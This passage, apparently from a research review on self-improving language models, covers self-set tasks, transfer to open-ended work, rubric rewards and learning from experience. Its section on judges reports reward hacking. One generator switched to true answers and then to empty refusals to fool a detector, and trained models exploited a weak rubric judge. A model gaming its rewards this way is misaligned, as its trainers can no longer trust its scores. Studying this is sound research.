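A stronger model can also write the questions, as in Socratic-Zero, where an outside teacher targets the solver's weaknesses. In Li and colleagues' comparison, Socratic-Zero reached a maths average of 56.1 with the 8-billion-parameter model, about the same as R-Diverse's 56.5. An outside teacher therefore isn't automatically better than a good memory like R-Diverse's, though this is one comparison on one model. Liu and colleagues count teaching by a stronger model as distillation, since the knowledge comes from the teacher. They would rather expand the learner itself, by adding parameters or allowing more computation per problem as training goes on.

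### Setting tasks by carrying them out

In the systems described so far, the proposer only writes a question. This works badly for tasks such as organising files or sending payments through several apps, where the proposer can't know in advance what is possible. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer first explores a simulated environment, then announces a task, carries it out and writes the final description. The computer saves the environment's final state. The solver begins from the same starting point, sees only the description, and succeeds if it reaches a matching final state.

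This guarantees that every task is possible and provides a check that doesn't depend on a vote. The proposer can also save intermediate states. If the task is to wash an apple and put it in the fridge, it might save one state after picking up the apple, one after washing it and one after putting it in the fridge. A solver that reaches two of these three states but fails the task gets a reward of 2/3.

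Partial credit matters because GRPO learns only from differences between attempts. If a solver succeeds with probability p, all G attempts in a group get the same reward with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

If the solver has a 1% chance of success on each attempt (p = 1%), every attempt in a group of eight (G = 8) will fail about 92% of the time, and the solver would learn nothing from those groups with a right-or-wrong reward. Partial credit lets it learn from a group in which every attempt failed, as long as some attempts got further than others.

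The researchers tested the method on ALFWorld, a text-based household, ScienceWorld, a text-based set of science tasks, and AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps. The figures are the percentages of test tasks completed:

| Training | ALFWorld, 4 billion parameters | ScienceWorld, 4 billion | AppWorld, 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero, adapted to these tasks | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
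| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on human-written tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

In AppWorld, Explorer-Zero did nearly as well as training on human tasks, and the 3-point difference is about as large as the margin of error. Combining self-written and human tasks worked best everywhere, so the self-written tasks must have taught the solver something the human ones didn't, or at least prepared it to learn more from them. But the combined runs also trained for longer in total, which may explain some of their advantage.

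These are probably the most impressive gains from self-set tasks in this group of studies, and the environment made them possible. People built the simulated apps and filled them with realistic accounts and messages. AppWorld reports five months of work on its data. A language model can use such an environment to discover which actions are possible and what they do, which it couldn't do by writing questions from memory. The saved states show whether the solver reached the same result as the proposer, but only a few simple rules check that the written description of the task fits that result.

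### How much a plateau proves

Most of these experiments use small models and short training runs. The models that declined have 4 or 8 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In R-Diverse, each round trains the Challenger for 5 steps and the Solver for 15, so the Solver gets only 75 steps over five rounds, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400. When a system gets worse after a few dozen steps, a badly designed reward or an unstable training method is a more natural explanation than a general limit on what a model can teach itself.

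The limited evidence on model size mostly favours larger models. R-Zero's 8-billion-parameter model declined far less than its 4-billion one. On puzzles like those they practised on, Absolute Zero's 7- and 14-billion models were still improving after 200 training steps, while the 3-billion model had levelled off. However, larger models might simply decline later.

Some runs ended while scores were still rising. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies the idea to models that answer questions about images. Its solver improved for three rounds, so the researchers added two more, and average accuracy continued to rise, reaching 56.6%. R-Diverse was also still improving after five rounds in its own paper, but it declined when Wang and colleagues ran it for longer.

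## Do the gains carry over to tasks that cannot be checked automatically?

A program can check a proof or run code, but it can't tell whether a letter of condolence is tactful or whether a legal argument would persuade a judge. Training on checkable problems might still help with such tasks, because a model could learn habits that are useful elsewhere, like considering several cases or looking for its own mistakes. Researchers have also tried training on open-ended tasks directly, using another source of feedback in place of the verifier. Many tests of "general" ability have an answer key too, so gains on them don't necessarily show transfer to tasks that can't be checked automatically.

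### From maths to other exams

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models and found that most of the models that did well in maths did not carry their gains over to other fields. Gains transferred better in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained to imitate worked solutions. To isolate the effect of the training method, the researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems, one to imitate a larger model's solutions and the other with a reward for each correct final answer.

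| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Advanced science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Conversational questions | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

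Reinforcement learning raised every score, while imitation training lowered several, but all of these tests have answers that can be marked right or wrong. The largest gains outside maths were in planning and conversational questions, where the base model scored about 10%. A score that low may partly mean that the model didn't give its answers in the expected form. For example, *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that a base model scored only 13% on a maths test, largely because it didn't follow the answer template. Imitation training, which taught it the template, raised the score to 55%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 65%.

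The gain on medical questions was only 2.6 points, which fits a broader pattern. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) compared models trained on maths, code or both with the same models before that training. On average, the trained models gained 11.08% in maths and 5.82% in code, but lost 0.27% on tasks that depend heavily on knowledge of a field. Training on knowledge-heavy tasks did help with maths and code. Maths training may improve how a model reasons but add few facts, which would explain why the transfer ran in only one direction.

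### From simple games to maths

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models through self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) and a negotiation game, then tested them on six maths benchmarks and two sets of mostly academic questions. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score rose from 34.0 to 44.5, although the self-play included no maths. Self-play on Kuhn poker alone raised the average to 43.4, while training the model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it only to 39.7.

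Self-play mattered because the opponent kept improving. When the model trained against a fixed opponent, one of Google's Gemini models, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores improved less than with self-play. Against a player that moved at random, training collapsed. Because the first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, the researchers also compared each result with the average for the same role. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

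Liu and colleagues think the games taught habits that are also useful in maths. They used GPT-4.1 to classify the models' reasoning, and late in training it found case-by-case analysis in 72% of game records and 71% of maths solutions. It found expected-value calculations in 78% of game records but only 28% of maths solutions, perhaps because fewer maths problems call for them. These figures show that the habits occur in both games and maths, but not that the models learned them from the games.

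SPIRAL's gains were also much smaller for models that had already had more training. Three base models improved by 8 to 10.5 points, an instruction-tuned Llama model by 2.0, and a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers by 1.4. The games therefore probably brought out many of the same abilities as other training does. Every benchmark had checkable answers, so SPIRAL shows transfer from one checkable domain to another, like Absolute Zero's transfer from Python puzzles to maths.

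### From maths to conversation

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing transfer to tasks without an answer key. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the type of prompt and whether the reward came from a verifier or from a reward model trained to imitate human preferences.

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the two tests in the last columns, consist of open-ended requests. Another language model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The score is the share of comparisons won, which AlpacaEval adjusts for answer length.

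| Training prompts | Source of reward | Maths (MATH500) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Questions from many fields | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Questions from many fields | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

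Training on maths with a verifier made the model much better at conversation, so the gains do carry over to tasks that can't be checked automatically. But it scored only about half as high on AlpacaEval as the model trained on conversation. General-Reasoner, which had 46 times as many checkable questions from many fields, also scored lower than the conversation-trained model, at 30.3.

Conversation training improved maths about as much as maths training did, although the reward model was never given a correct answer. Training with the verifier still did better on the hardest competition problems, scoring 14.3% on AIME against 11.7%. In SPIRAL, the same base model reached 78.2% on MATH500 after playing games. It's unlikely that the model learned the same mathematics from maths, conversation and poker, so most of this gain probably came from abilities it already had. Better formatting explains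 little of the gain, since Yin and colleagues found that reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%.

The reward model and the judge could favor the same kinds of answer, which would exaggerate the benefit of conversation training. A shared bias toward long or heavily formatted answers can't be the whole explanation, because the gap on Arena-Hard remained when the scoring adjusted for both (77.0 against 62.8). Yin and colleagues did not ask people to judge the answers, and their tests provide little evidence about long professional documents such as contracts.

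### Scoring answers with a rubric

A rubric splits the question of whether an answer is good into smaller ones that are easier to check. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. GPT-4o or o3-mini, two OpenAI models, turned a reference answer to each question into a list of criteria. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged the answers that the trained model wrote. In the simplest version, the reward is

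r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ),

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight.

One of their questions concerns a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood. It asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 units (milliequivalents), but the reference answer recommends starting with only about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm. The rubric has seven criteria:

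| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction should be partial | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values correctly | 0.7 |
| Says what the base deficit of 40 indicates | 0.3 |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 |

The weights add up to 5.3, so an answer that meets every criterion except the two about blood values and the base deficit scores 4.3 / 5.3, or about 0.81. An answer that uses the formula and the patient's data correctly but recommends the full 780 units scores 1.7 / 5.3, or 0.32, although its advice is dangerous. A careless judge might also credit the calculation without noticing that the lower dose is missing, which would raise the score to 2.4 / 5.3, or 0.45.

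In the version that worked best, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one overall mark from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, training with rubrics beat training with a judge that had no rubric:

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
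| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by a model were as good as those written by people, but only when the model had a reference answer to work from. GPT-4o-mini also served as the judge in the main evaluation, so some of the improvement there may reflect its biases. The models trained with rubrics also did better on multiple-choice science questions, where those biases can't have helped them, but the gain was at most 7% relative to training without a rubric, compared with 31% on HealthBench.

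Rubrics can also supplement a verifier. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, cites a study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

### Rewards from the model's own probabilities

*G-Zero* reviews another group of methods, which use a reference answer but no judge. The model writes its reasoning, and the reward depends on the probability it then assigns to the reference answer. Suppose the reference answer to a legal question is "the tenant must give two months' notice". If the model gives this sentence a probability of 30% after one chain of reasoning and 2% after another, the first chain gets a higher reward. This avoids having to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. A known problem is that the reasoning can become shorter and worse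 during training.

These methods still need a known good answer. *GeneralThinker* (2026), which also uses likelihoods to guide training, aims to go beyond narrowly verifiable settings. But it scores all its benchmarks, including the "general-domain" ones, by exact match with a known answer.

G-Zero's signal needs no reference answer. Its Generator answers each of the Proposer's requests twice, once without the Proposer's hint and once with it. The signal, δ, measures how much less likely the hint makes the unaided answer:

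δ = average over its tokens of [log P(token without the hint) − log P(token with the hint)].

If the hint lowers a typical token's probability from 0.50 to 0.475, δ is about 0.05, which is close to the averages in G-Zero's training data. The Proposer's reward increases with δ and decreases for long hints and repeated questions. The Generator learns to prefer the answer it gave with the hint to the one it gave without it. It trains only on the half of these pairs with the smaller δ, partly because a large δ may mean that the hint gave the answer away.

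But a hint can change an answer without improving it. A hint that wrongly named Sydney as Australia's capital would also make the original answer less likely. The researchers prove that the method approaches the best possible policy in a simplified setting, but the guarantee is useful only if the hinted answers are nearly always better, which the training loop doesn't check because it has no judge.

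After two rounds, the average score rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Six of the seven scores averaged come from tests with checkable answers. On AlpacaEval, the only open-ended test, Llama's score rose from 24.1 to 27.9 and Qwen's fell from 8.9 to 8.5. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, training with a reward model based on human preferences raised a smaller Qwen model's score on the same benchmark by 57 points. The two groups used different judges, but that could hardly account for such a large difference.

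The substitutes differ in how much they take from outside:

| Substitute | What sets the reward | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A prediction of what people would prefer | Many human choices between answers |
| Rubric | A judge that goes through a list of criteria | Reference answers, a model to write the rubrics and another to judge |
| Probability of a reference answer | The model's own probabilities | Reference answers |
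| G-Zero | The effect of a hint on the model's own probabilities | Task types that people listed in the Proposer's instructions |

### Judges during longer training

DeepSeek had avoided learned judges because models exploited them, which also happened in *Hallucination Self-Play*. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find claims that a given document doesn't support. A second model, the generator, wrote such claims and received a higher reward the less often the detector caught them, as long as the detector sometimes did.

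The generator soon learned to write true answers. The detector rarely flagged these, so they earned a high reward and entered the detector's training data labelled "unsupported". The researchers then rewarded the generator only if its answer left out the known correct answer or named something that appeared in neither the question nor the document. The generator switched to refusals and empty replies, which also leave out the correct answer, until the researchers penalised those too. The final detector matched or beat some much larger models, but the system relied on human-labelled examples and existing answer keys.

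*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured how such exploitation develops. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and separately against a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic checked the results but did not influence the training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted how many of the criteria the training judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three panel models.

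Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Larger models exploited the weak judge just as much.

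The two judges made similar mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one.

The rubrics themselves were a further problem, which a better judge didn't solve. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubrics, but preferred the model from before training when they compared the same answers without them. The earlier model's answers were less complete but more accurate, concise and relevant. Rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include, and it is hard to list in advance every false or useless statement a model might add. Gunjal and colleagues had already found that leaving out the criteria for avoiding mistakes made no difference to the HealthBench score.

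Researchers have proposed some partial remedies. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model's normal behaviour with its behaviour when it could see the rubric. The difference stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's scores stopped improving, so it could show when to stop training without a second judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of criteria at each step so that the model can't keep optimising for the same list, and *RubricArmor* (2026) checks rubrics for flaws before training begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give judges known biases to see exactly when a model starts exploiting them.

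### How far can checking reach?

Optimists point out that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. Sudoku is an extreme case, but Gunjal and colleagues found something similar in medicine. With a rubric, model judges of every size became better at telling a doctor-approved answer from a worse version of it, and the smallest judges improved most. So even a fairly weak model can be a useful judge with a rubric. Sceptics can reply that the rubrics worked best when they came from good reference answers, which don't exist for new questions.

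Researchers can also build verifiers for more fields. *Golden Goose* (2026) turns ordinary text into checkable tasks by hiding a passage and asking the model to choose it from several options. It produced more than 700,000 tasks from sources including textbooks and mathematical proofs. A model that had almost stopped improving on its earlier problems began to improve steadily again when trained on these tasks. *Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026) builds checkable tasks for agriculture, law and medicine, though it tests them mainly on small models. But recognising the right passage is easier than writing it. General-Reasoner's weak result on AlpacaEval also suggests that broader checkable training doesn't produce good open-ended answers by itself.

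A model can sometimes practise on checkable problems that resemble the one it needs to solve. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) gave a model hard programming problems without any way to check its answers. The model wrote simpler related problems and programs that solved them, then trained on those. Its success rate on the original problems rose by 35 percentage points, but the method failed where the model had almost no chance of solving the problem before this training. This is good evidence that a verifier for the target problem isn't always necessary. However, every practice problem was a program that a computer could run, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be for a legal brief.

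Sceptics also argue that the checkable part of a job is often not the hard part. In the bicarbonate question, a calculator can confirm the 780 units, but the important decision is to give much less. The rubric rewards that decision only because the reference answer contained it. If a model found a better treatment that the reference answer didn't mention, the rubric would count it as a mistake.

The other sceptical argument is that judges are least reliable on the answers that training has only just produced. Mahmoud and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge of medical answers. On answers from before training, it wrongly accepted a criterion in about 10% of its judgments. Of the criteria it newly credited during training, 39% were wrongly accepted at first and 65% later. The 10% figure has a different base and isn't directly comparable with the other two, but the increase during training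 is clear. Answers that fool the judge may be much easier to produce than better answers.

Optimists can answer that judges improve along with other models. In the same experiments, the stronger judge agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, compared with 76–83% for the weaker one, and its error rate didn't rise during training. But the panel is itself a stand-in for human experts, and its members agree with human graders about as well as the graders agree with each other. That is enough to train a model towards the level of those experts, but it helps little in deciding who is right when a model and the experts disagree.

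## Can experience replace human data?

When a model and a panel of doctors disagree about a treatment, treating patients and recording who recovers might settle the question in a way that another judge's opinion won't. David Silver, first author of the AlphaGo Zero paper, and Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding reinforcement learning, think AI should learn mainly from the results of its actions. Their proposal needs much less human data than today's language models, but it needs more external data, because the results of actions in the world also come from outside the training loop.

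### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton divide recent AI into periods. Programs like AlphaZero learned in simulations and mastered narrow tasks. Language models then learned from human text and became much more general, but Silver and Sutton think these models lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. In the next period, agents would learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions.

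Such an agent would learn from one long stream of experience. Language models today retain little from one conversation to the next. An agent connected to someone's fitness tracker could follow their sleep and exercise for months and find out which advice worked.

Its rewards would also be "grounded", meaning that they measure what happened. Suppose a model writes cake recipes. Someone who grades a recipe by reading it is predicting how the cake will taste, while someone who eats the cake can report how it tasted. Both judgments come from people, but only the person who eats the cake can reward a recipe that looks wrong on paper and tastes good. Silver and Sutton say that experience and human data aren't exact opposites. A dog learns entirely from experience, and people are part of that experience.

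A user might ask the agent to improve their fitness. A neural network would combine their heart rate, sleep and step count into one reward, and adjust the combination if the user was unhappy with the results. If the agent raised the step count by sending the user out at midnight, they would complain, and the network would give steps less weight. Silver and Sutton hope that a little human feedback can direct a lot of learning this way. But users can only complain about what they notice, so their feedback would do little about a harm that takes years to appear.

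Their main argument against human data is that it limits performance. Most of the high-quality sources have been used up or soon will be, and existing text doesn't contain undiscovered theorems and technologies. An agent trained on human ratings can't find strategies that the raters undervalue. A model trained on human data may also learn people's mistakes. If it had been trained on the thinking of 1,000 years ago, it might have explained a physical problem in religious terms, and people needed experiments to move beyond such explanations.

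These are good reasons not to rely on imitation or ratings alone, but weaker reasons to avoid starting from human text. A language model produced OpenAI's formally verified proofs of 2026, and it still proved things that nobody had proved before. Silver and Sutton's own leading example, AlphaProof, started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated a hundred million more.

AlphaProof's experience also came from a proof checker, so its results are evidence about closed domains. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning agents didn't move from simulations with exact rewards to open-ended real-world problems. They expect this to change because agents can now operate computers and reason about a much wider range of problems. Their paper has no experiments to test this forecast.

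### Silver's company

Silver left DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that wants to build a "superlearner". It has raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*. Silver told the magazine that human data is "like a kind of fossil fuel" that has provided a shortcut. He compared systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel and said they could go on learning "forever, without limit". But endless experience doesn't guarantee endless improvement. In Go, for example, a system can't improve beyond the best possible play.

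He also imagined a language model released in a world where everyone believed the earth was flat. He argued that it would keep making the same mistake, even if it kept improving its own code, because it couldn't interact with the world. This is probably too pessimistic about text. People who believed in a flat earth could still have written down that ships disappear hull first and that the earth's shadow on the moon is round, and a model that reasoned well enough could draw the right conclusion from those records. But if nobody had recorded such observations, the model couldn't discover the earth's shape by reasoning alone.

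Ineffable's plan appears to involve a lot of simulation. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, its investors Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin of Sequoia Capital describe an agent that learns "in a world built to teach it", without pretraining or imitation. Fast AI Jobs also lists an Ineffable advertisement for a technical post in "Simulated Universes".

This fits poorly with the flat-earth example. People who believed the earth was flat would build a simulator with a flat earth. An agent could sail in it for a million simulated years and never see a ship disappear hull first. It might still learn to explore and test ideas, then use these skills to correct its beliefs in the real world. The company would have to show that such skills carry over.

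Ineffable Intelligence hasn't yet shown that experience can replace human data. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, reported on the company's supply of computing power, and in September Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reported on its new hires. Neither article mentions a research result. Three of the new hires worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program that reached the top rank only when its training started from human games.

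### Why Sutton distrusts simulators

Sutton has also started a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called synthetic data "a big mistake". AI developers generate this data with programs or models when they run short of human text.

His reason is that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, which he and Javed call the big world hypothesis. One argument for this is that the world contains other agents, and no agent can hold a complete model of another that is equally complex. Every agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations, and it has to keep learning because the approximation it needs changes with its surroundings. A simulator that people write in advance is smaller still. Sutton's examples of what it would miss include the wear in a robot's motors and what the people across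 the table are thinking.

Javed objects that people still have to decide which synthetic data are worth generating. If someone wants a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat, they first need experts who know what the training data should contain. A drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need those experts.

The interviewers replied that several newer self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation and then adapt their systems to real roads. Javed answered that engineers had probably built the simulator, compared it with real driving, fixed the differences and repeated this many times. The car therefore learns from engineers who have learned from the world. Javed accepts simulation, but he thinks agents should learn "from simulators they make themselves", because they can then correct the simulator whenever a prediction fails.

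Sutton said he knew of no system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it, though he expected somebody to find a counterexample. MuZero is a counterexample, at least for games. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered itself, is harder to dismiss. MuZero predicts the effect of one move at a time, whereas a person planning a trip thinks in larger steps, such as "fly to London".

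Critics of Sutton's view can point out that synthetic data are already widely used. The Next Web's report on the interview notes that Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on roughly 400 billion synthetic tokens, and that Nvidia has released a collection of about 10 trillion. It adds that Sutton's objection is weakest in maths and code, where a computer can check the answers.

Sutton is right that every simulator leaves out almost everything, but a useful simulator only has to include what matters for the task. A chess simulator can leave out the weight of the pieces. But outside games, it is hard to know in advance what will matter. The Physical Atari experiments show that even small differences between training and later use can matter a lot.

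A neural network that learns from a single stream of experience can lose much of what it knew before if it updates all its weights after each new example, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The programming tool Cursor avoids this by collecting data from many users and updating its model in large batches, but that doesn't help an agent that has to learn from one person. Sutton proposes giving every weight its own learning speed, so that a new example changes only a few of them much. He would also keep adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training gradually reduces the variety that a network starts with. Sutton and Javed would have to train a new model from scratch with these methods, and they hope to have the learning method working within a couple of years.

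### How quickly the world answers

AlphaGo Zero finished 4.9 million training games in three days by playing many at once. At 0.4 seconds per move, a game of 250 moves takes 100 seconds, so the program would have had to play about 1,900 games at a time. If 1,900 laboratories ran one-week experiments in parallel, they would need about 50 years to complete 4.9 million experiments.

Many results take longer than a week. Silver and Sutton give the example of a new drug, which needs real-world trials even if AI helped design it. They write that these delays may put a "natural brake" on how fast AI can improve itself.

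Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, uses a related point to argue against an intelligence explosion. He starts from a formula by the philosopher Nick Bostrom,

dI/dt = O / R,

where I is a system's intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it, and R is how strongly it resists improvement. Suppose the effort equals the system's intelligence, so O = I. If R stays at 1, a system with an intelligence of 100 gains 100 points per unit of time, one with 200 gains 200, and growth is exponential. But if improvements get harder to find and R = 1 + I, the system never gains more than 1 point per unit of time, however intelligent it becomes.

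Benthall then asks how a system could get better at prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. It could calculate more accurately, until its calculations are perfect, or faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can't sensibly improve its prior beliefs, the ones it holds before seeing any evidence, without using evidence. That leaves better data, which has no fixed limit. But a system can't collect data entirely by itself, because it has to interact with whatever it is learning about.

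The last step is sound, but the argument gives little indication of how far current systems are from the other limits. AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman play without any new observations, so better calculation alone can improve performance a great deal in some domains. Benthall also doesn't show that data become harder to collect as a system gets more intelligent. A more capable system might design better experiments, which would make R smaller. He concedes that his argument isn't decisive.

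In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using games as a guide to real tasks. Human chess players fall far short of the best possible play, which leaves computers plenty of room to do better. They think few real tasks are like this. In forecasting elections, for example, they expect much of the error to remain no matter who makes the forecast, because the outcome depends on events nobody can foresee. If they are right, faster feedback would help only up to a point.

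### Learning more from fewer observations

The comparison with 4.9 million games holds only if an AI system needs as many experiments as AlphaGo Zero needed games. It may need far fewer. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a certain bacterium, each test takes a week, and the compounds don't affect each other. Testing them one at a time could take almost 20 years. But a chemist could number the compounds in binary and prepare ten mixtures, one for each digit, containing all the compounds with a 1 in that place. The ten results give the right compound's number. If the chemist runs all ten tests at once, the chemist has the answer in a week. But no experimental design can shorten that week, because the bacteria need that long to grow.

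Learned models can also reduce the number of observations an agent needs. The DayDreamer robot, which walked within about an hour, used its sensor readings to train a model of how its body moved, then practised inside that model, much as Javed recommends. Another approach is to learn more from each failure. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent reflects on the feedback from an attempt and tries again. The agent then learns to behave in the improved way without reflecting first. On control and reasoning tasks, this was more efficient than standard reinforcement learning.

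Running many agents in parallel helps when experience is scarce but each piece arrives quickly. If 10,000 cars each drive for one hour, together they collect more than a year of continuous driving. That is enough to encounter many unusual situations, but it doesn't show whether a sensor will still work after five winters.

For slow outcomes like this, researchers often substitute a measurement that is available sooner. A drug company can measure blood pressure after a month instead of counting heart attacks over ten years, and an AI system could learn from the monthly measurements. Most of the rewards that Silver and Sutton suggest for health, such as resting heart rate and hours of sleep, are substitutes. They make feedback much faster, but a drug can improve a measurement without helping the patient, and researchers can find that out only by running the slower study.

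## Can the loop run on open-ended research?

AI research is one of the best candidates outside games for a system that learns from its own attempts, because most of its experiments run on a computer. Researchers can test a new training method by training a model with it and measuring the result, whereas a drug trial can take years. But open-ended research also includes choosing the question and judging the result, and there is no verifier for either.

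### What could check each step

| Step | What could check it | How long a check takes |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Expert opinion, or whether others later build on the answer | Hours for an opinion, years for the later work |
| Design a test | Expert review of the plan | Hours to days |
| Write the code | Automatic tests and error messages | Seconds to minutes |
| Run the experiment | Logs and a repeat run | Minutes for a small model, months for a very large one |
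| Interpret the result | Further experiments that could prove the interpretation wrong | At least as long as another experiment |
| Judge its worth | Peer review, or whether others adopt the idea | Months to years |

Only the code can be checked nearly as quickly, and with nearly as little computing power, as a game of Go can be scored. Experiments give clear numbers but can take a great deal of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10% to the final training of its models.

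Peer review, the usual check on whether a result is worth publishing, is unreliable. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe two tests at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of them. If each committee accepts 25 out of 100 papers and they disagree on 25, then each would reject about half of the papers the other accepts. A model trained on such decisions would often get its reward by luck.

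Chen and colleagues point out that choosing a question involves two tasks. The first is judging proposed questions, which is at least a form of checking, and researchers have begun to measure how well models do it. On SoundnessBench, a test of 1,099 research proposals based on conference submissions, twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic about the proposals. The second task is thinking of questions and noticing when one is no longer worth answering. This is not a form of checking, so a system with a perfect verifier could still become excellent at answering a question that nobody needs answered.

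So far, people have built self-improving systems mostly in fields where work is easy to check. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, found 55 such systems across 22 fields and ranked the fields by how people check practical work in them. In 53 of the systems, the check was an automatic test, a simulation or the reproduction of a known result. Economics, history and philosophy had no such systems, although models answer exam questions in these fields about as well as in some fields that have them. The ranking is Tan and colleagues' own, and researchers may have started where experiments are easiest.

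### Research with a score

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves programs by having a language model propose changes to them. A computer runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. According to Chen and colleagues, the system produced faster programs for matrix multiplication, better scheduling in Google's data centres and simpler circuits for AI chips. Engineers have since applied the method to other production software.

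These results feed back into AI development, since faster matrix multiplication makes the next model cheaper to train. They don't by themselves make that model better at finding further improvements. Some of these gains also have a low limit. As Cunningham and colleagues note, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, has reported especially large gains in making code faster. Claude's speed-up on one benchmark rose from 3-fold to 52-fold in under a year, according to Gaugr. Running time is easy to measure, so a model can try many changes and keep the ones that make the code faster. But the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can identify which programs are worth speeding up.

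Chen and colleagues describe a system called A-Evolve-Training that did a larger part of the work. It spent several weeks improving a pretrained 30-billion-parameter model without human help. It proposed changes to the data and the training method, ran the training, read the results and decided what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry, and placed 8th out of roughly 4,000.

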